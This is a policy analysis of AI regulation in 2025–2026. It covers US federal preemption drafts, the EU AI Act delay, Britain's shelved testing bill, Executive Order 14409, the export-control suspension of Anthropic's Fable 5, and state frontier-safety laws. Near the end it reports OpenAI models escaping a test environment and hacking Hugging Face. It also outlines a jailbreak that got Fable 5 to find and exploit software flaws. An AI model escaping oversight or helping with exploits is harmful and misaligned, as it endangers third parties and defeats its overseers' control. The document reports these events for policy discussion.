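A 269-page discussion draft from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and replace them with federal duties. Under the draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, states could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that California would lose its requirement that developers summarise their training data, and that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

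The federal draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for judging and managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover the security of unpublished weights and the danger of a model escaping oversight while the company uses it internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft requires audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

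Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would have given the country its first general federal safety law for frontier AI. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the present floor on state laws into "a federal ceiling". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. Obernolte said it would keep the United States in the lead, and Trahan said it would meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". Neither named China in announcing it. Rivalry is unlikely to have been the main reason for the draft, since leadership was one of several stated aims and the draft would have burdened the leading American developers more than the moratorium would have.

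By September, Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill with a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would override state laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had not published a text. Neither the Senate bill nor the House draft has become law, and the House draft will need renewed support after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to persist, although she thinks a federal standard is now possible.

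### Europe stops the clock

The European Union passed its main AI safety law, the AI Act, in 2024 and then postponed the most demanding part. The Act requires measures such as risk management, human oversight and good data for "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring or as a safety component in a medical device. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

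| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In general, the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes their design significantly. Private companies that sell a system during the 16-month delay may therefore never have to make it comply.

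The official reason was that technical standards were late. A company that follows approved standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second one in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

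This reason is credible, because the standards were missing and companies would otherwise have had to guess what inspectors wanted. But it does not fully explain the choice, because the Act does not make the standards compulsory. The EU could have applied the duties on time and enforced them leniently at first.

Competitiveness was the other stated reason. Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the language of "simplification" and "burden reduction" around the omnibus. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements.

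European leaders worry about falling behind both the United States and China, but the direct pressure came from Washington. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Rivalry with China was at most a small part of the justification for the delay. The delay is also a poor way to gain on a rival, because the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so they benefit as well.

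The omnibus simplified duties for smaller organisations but tightened the Act in one respect, extending the ban on harmful uses to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, planned a short bill that would have made companies submit their large language models to the AI Safety Institute for testing. Ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas 2024 but delayed it until at least summer 2025 because they feared it would discourage American companies from investing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that the media also linked the delay to an effort to avoid American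 tariffs.

The reasons have changed several times since then, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, next wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting until after May 2026. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the testing institute needed no further legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong.

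At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A technology lawyer replied that he was overstating the law, since developers can train on licensed material and those who use unlicensed material usually risk only a civil suit (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Narayan also missed the purpose of the original bill, because a model trained in California can harm British users and a testing duty could have covered it.

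By mid-October ministers were looking for a substitute. The Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would consider using a cyber security bill already before Parliament to introduce reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. An amendment to the same bill would let officials inspect AI companies and require them to test their models.

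The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that international agreement on common principles should come before a British AI law. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on the principles in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no date for a bill, although Parliament's human rights committee called for one in September.

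Almost none of this involves rivalry with China. The first delay seems to have come from dependence on an ally, the United States, though most of the evidence for ministers' motives is anonymous. That dependence has continued. American companies promised most of the £31 billion in investment announced alongside a technology agreement with Washington in 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the agreement have restarted, but efforts to settle the dispute over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules remain stalled. Ministers have given so many different reasons for the same result that no single one is very convincing.

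### The case for fewer rules

Deregulators have better arguments than competition with China. The most familiar is that a patchwork of state laws is costly to comply with. A company that sells across the United States has to study every state's law and either adapt its product to each or follow the strictest everywhere. If it follows the strictest, a few large states effectively set policy for the rest. The usual reply is that a good federal law would solve this problem, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them. That objection applies less to the House draft, which would preempt only some state laws and add federal duties.

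Fixed costs also burden small firms more. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance for certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. That is about 2.4% to 4% of annual revenue for a firm with one product and €1 million in revenue, but a negligible share for a large company. This objection is strong against laws like Colorado's original one, which covered many ordinary businesses, though it exempted the smallest from some duties. It hardly applies to the House draft's frontier duties, because a developer with $500 million in revenue isn't small.

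Regulation may also keep useful products away from the public. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no general AI law, so its 7% must result from other rules or commercial choices. The AI Act could have caused some of the four-percentage-point difference between Britain and the EU, but that effect would be modest.

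The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown these rules work. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. A deregulator can reasonably conclude that the law produced paperwork for a few firms and little protection for applicants. The law's defenders can blame its design, because it gave employers much discretion to decide whether it covered them.

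Most of the rules in dispute have no record of this kind because governments postponed or repealed them before they took effect. Weak evidence is therefore a reason to try rules on a limited scale and measure the results, which state laws make possible. If Colorado enforces its new law in 2027, researchers will be able to compare hiring and lending there with hiring and lending in neighbouring states that have no such law. A broad federal ban on state rules would prevent that comparison.

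## Pre-release testing returns as a national-security measure

Britain shelved its bill on compulsory testing and the United States revoked its reporting requirement, but both governments kept the institutes that test AI models. In 2025 they renamed the institutes and narrowed the lists of harms they look for. In 2026 American officials went beyond testing and, for several weeks, influenced or controlled who could use the newest models from two American companies.

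### New names for the testing institutes

The British institute changed less than its new name suggests. Kyle announced the name on 14 February 2025 and said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

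In a letter ten days later to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, which the institute had dropped. He had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Much of the institute's work therefore still concerns safety.

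The American institute changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still part of the standards agency NIST, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it had aimed to reduce the risks of models and worked on watermarks that identify AI-made content. CAISI tests American models for dangers, concentrating on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also has to argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

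Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used regulations "under the guise of national security", and a year later his department cited national security to block an American company's models.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

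Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after their public release and does joint research with the companies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, and testers want to know what someone could do with it after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards.

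Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the testing's aims, so developers can choose whether to fix the problems CAISI finds. Another aim is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with protecting users.

### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Large programs usually contain flaws that nobody has noticed. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in, while a defender who finds it first can repair it. Such a model helps whoever gets it first, so defenders gain a lot from a few weeks' head start.

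That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting and warned them about Mythos. Some of the president's allies then proposed better ways to get such models to trusted security experts, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

In the relative-gains model, rivalry strengthens the case for testing if officials count public safety as part of national strength. Mythos gave them a reason to, because a flaw in a bank's software both endangers customers and gives a hostile state a way in. The timing fits this explanation better than a general shift toward supporting regulation, since the administration was still attacking state AI laws that spring.

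### Ninety days become thirty

In May, officials drafted an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American government networks, would have run classified evaluations. This process would have been separate from CAISI's, according to PPC Land, so a company might have had to deal with both.

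President Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China, that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", and that he thought the order "could have been a blocker". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a second possible reason, citing some sources who said several technology executives could not attend.

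The text changed before Trump signed the order on 2 June, which a scheduling problem would not explain. The period of access fell from 90 days to 30. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes this as a concession to concerns about Chinese competition that left the core of the draft intact, including the classified review. Rivalry with China therefore affected the order in two ways. Fear of cyberattacks, including by hostile states, helped produce the order, and fear of losing the lead shortened the access period. In the model, a longer review raises c but not d.

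### How Executive Order 14409 works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
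3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. One for cyber abilities might give a model programs with hidden flaws and count how many it can find and exploit. The government has good reasons to keep such tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But the threshold is also secret, whereas under Biden's Executive Order 14110 a company could work out for itself whether its model had used enough computing power to be covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classification gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its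 review without telling the public.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often say it ends at public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If they have it for two weeks, the public gets it 44 days after the government does.

The order also requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate to find and fix software flaws. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

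Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Agencies could still block a model using their existing powers under other laws, which section 5(a) preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

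### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before the release, the company had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers to try to break Fable 5's safeguards.

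On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models. An export control can apply inside the United States because giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export". The ban therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

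The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

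Anthropic complied but objected. The letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The company understood the technique to consist mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws found this way were minor, and that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

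The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

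If those tests are right, the directive only kept from foreign users what they could already get from a Chinese model. The harm to the United States was large, because an American company had to withdraw a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In the model of relative gains, c would be large and d close to zero. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. Officials may also have feared that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one that exposed all of the model's cyber abilities. They have not published their evidence, so nobody outside the government can check it.

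The controls came off in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. |
| 30 June | Lutnick writes to Anthropic that neither model needs an export licence any longer. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores general access to Fable 5. |

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It did so in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extremely strong, it saw less reason for alarm than the department it belongs to.

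Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, including access to their safeguards. It promised staff to work with the testers, a large amount of computing power, and rapid notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but together the promises go well beyond the 30 days of access in the order. It is unknown whether officials demanded these commitments in return for lifting the controls.

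The episode also showed that companies and officials had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, although the companies drafting it would benefit from lenient scores.

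### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody may read

OpenAI faced a milder restriction, a 12-day delay that it attributed to a government request, not a legal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

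At the start of August, the administration completed the framework required by the executive order and invited companies to the White House to discuss it. An official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the text, the measures used in testing and the starting date remained secret.

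Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its institute depends on developers for early access. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to certain models whose code developers do not publish. If so, a model with openly published weights would escape review even if it had the same cyber abilities, and nobody could recall it once others had copied it.

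Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It reached an agreement with the government later that month. But by early November, the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

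### Is it a licensing system?

Critics with quite different politics say the order is compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, described it as "de facto involuntary licensing". Its main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently including the administration. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the argument at the greatest length.

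Under a licensing system, a company needs government permission before it can sell its product. In June and July, officials decided when Fable 5 could return and which organisations could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI waited for their approval before launching GPT-5.6 broadly. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. The Center argues that other developers saw what happened to Anthropic and will treat a request as an order. They know that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to designate it a "supply chain risk", so they may fear punishment in other areas if they refuse.

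The argument that the system remains voluntary rests on the order's text, which does not require developers to submit models, sets no penalty for staying out, and, in section 3(c), rules out using the order to create a licence. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models under export law, which it could have done without the order. That action was directed at foreign nationals and lasted 18 days. OpenAI could, in principle, have refused. Soon after the signing, Ropes & Gray (2026) took an intermediate position, saying that the order was explicitly voluntary but that companies could come to feel they had to accept its review periods and its tier of trusted partners.

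The defenders are right about the order, but companies face the order and export law together. A developer that skips the review breaks no rule, yet the Commerce Department can send it a letter the day after release. For these two models, the combination worked much like licensing. Two cases in one month are not enough to show that it still does, and the framework's secrecy makes this hard to find out. The best evidence that the review is voluntary in practice would be a company that declined it, released a model as capable as Mythos 5 and suffered no consequences.

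Developers now bear much of the burden of licensing but cannot rely on the outcome, so in that respect the arrangement is worse for them than a licence. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the release, but still received the letter three days after it. Under a formal licence, the company would have known before 9 June whether it could go ahead, and there would probably have been set conditions for withdrawing permission.

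### How it differs from a safety rule

The order is largely a safety measure, even though an intelligence agency leads the testing, because it is meant to protect hospitals, banks and utilities from anyone who might misuse a powerful model, including criminals. The directive was a security rule, since it depended on users' nationality.

The table compares the American arrangements with the kind of testing duty a legislature might write to protect the public. The right-hand column is an ideal, and real laws often fall short of it. For example, New York City's audits of hiring software are little used.

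| | Testing under the 2026 arrangements | A testing duty in a safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA and other agencies; CAISI under separate agreements | The developer, with an independent auditor or regulator checking |
| For which harms | Cyberattacks; CAISI also covers biological and chemical weapons | Those listed in the law, which can include accidents |
| Who sees the results | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | The regulator, with a summary for the public |
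| Who can appeal | Nobody under the order | The company, and sometimes people harmed |
| What goes untested | Discrimination, bad advice, harm to children and most other faults | Whatever the law leaves out |

The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than most auditors do, and it can use classified information about what adversaries are trying. It also does not depend on developers for income, whereas a commercial auditor might. However, its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, while leaving the final decision with the government. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have the secure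 buildings and staff.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Companies now have no way to know how to qualify, and the benefits could be large. A bank with early access can find and fix flaws in its software weeks before its competitors can. The Center for American Progress describes a more alarming hypothetical, in which officials give one political party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other party's. There is no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but it would be hard to detect without public criteria.

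Secrecy about results affects users too. A hospital considering buying a covered model has no right to see what the NSA found, even if the finding bears on the hospital's own security. Officials could publish the kinds of tests they ran and whether the model passed, but withhold descriptions of the weaknesses, which would help attackers.

The order provides no appeal, and under section 5(c) it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which is easier for a large company with many contacts in Washington than for a small one. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic has asked for something similar, and the senators negotiating a federal AI bill would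 also let companies challenge a block in court. There is more support for letting the government stop a release than for letting it do so without a published procedure.

The largest difference is the narrow range of harms tested. The Center cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which divides the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The NSA's benchmark covers one kind of misuse, and CAISI's work on weapons adds two more. Malfunctions get much less attention. A test of cyber abilities measures whether a model can carry out an attack when asked, but not how likely it is to do so unasked, as an OpenAI model did when it escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems.

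The benchmark does not cover discrimination, misleading advice or harm to children who use chatbots. For example, the NSA's 30 days with the model would not help a job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects. Earlier rules against such harms applied mostly to businesses using AI, not to developers of frontier models, so a better benchmark would not replace those rules.

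## AI safety rules that became stricter despite competition

The federal tests of 2026 are formally voluntary and cover only a few dangers to national security. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have passed binding safety rules with broader aims for developers of frontier models. Several legislatures, including Congress, have also acted on chatbots that children use and on sexual deepfakes. Many of these laws require much less than their sponsors first proposed.

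### Three state laws on frontier models

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and its final version in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked executive order. Most of their duties apply only to "large" developers of such models.

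| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Size threshold for a large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
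| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it responds if so, and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. As in the House draft, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

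SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can therefore choose weak safeguards, but the attorney general can sue if it ignores them or misleads the public about them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write regulations, so officials could make the details stricter without a new law.

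Illinois went furthest by requiring audits. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and report any material departure from the law's requirements. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may redact the report before sending it to the state. The auditor also checks compliance with the company's own framework rather than the safety of its models, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

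### Europe and South Korea

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 and stayed in force when the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Companies that offer such models in Europe must document them, explain them to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The company that makes such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

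The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

This law is considerably stricter than the American state laws. Its computing threshold is a tenth as high, it doesn't exempt companies with less revenue, and it requires makers of the riskiest models to evaluate them. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to 3% of that, or $300 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million. Most leading American developers signed the code of practice that helps companies comply, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and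 security.

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with generative AI. Those that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and provide for human oversight. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also commits the state to supporting the AI industry.

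### Chatbots, children and sexual deepfakes

Companion chatbots imitate a friend or partner, and some users become very attached to them. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

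Newsom signed SB 243 two months later. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots in California have had to maintain a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

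In September 2026 California added SB 1119, which requires chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue under it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found no similar right in the other bills it reviewed, which leave enforcement to state officials. The three frontier laws also leave fines to the attorney general. Families therefore have a stronger legal remedy against a chatbot company than catastrophe victims would have under the frontier laws, though those victims could still sue under ordinary liability law.

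Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes in the same spring that the House voted to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

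The Take It Down Act places duties on people who publish nonconsensual intimate images and on platforms, so a company that makes an image generator has no new duty unless it also runs a platform. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools and the EU's new ban go further because they apply to the AI systems themselves.

### What legislators removed

SB 53 is a much weaker version of SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. New York also weakened RAISE considerably before adopting the final version.

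| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
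| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The most important part of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 is the ban on dangerous releases. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had taken an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 lets it decide only whether the developer kept its own promises and met its duties to publish and report. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. But California could have collected those fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, a condition that SB 53 doesn't have.

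SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. The final RAISE Act has no audit requirement, but sources differ on when it was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an audit among the duties Hochul signed, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

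Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could justify clearer definitions, but it does not explain the 90% cut in fines. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), San Francisco Public Press reporter Jason Winshell attributed the weakening of California's SB 53 to lobbying by technology companies.

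*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Existing practice, now binding

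California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. New York's legislators adopted almost the same wording. METR had counted twelve companies with such policies, so the laws did more to make existing promises binding than to change their content. A developer can no longer ignore a commitment in its framework. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

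The duty to report incidents went further beyond existing practice, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California under this part of the law.

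Two of OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would probably have covered the escape, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed it. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's narrow definition, so their laws might not cover a similar incident in 2027 either.

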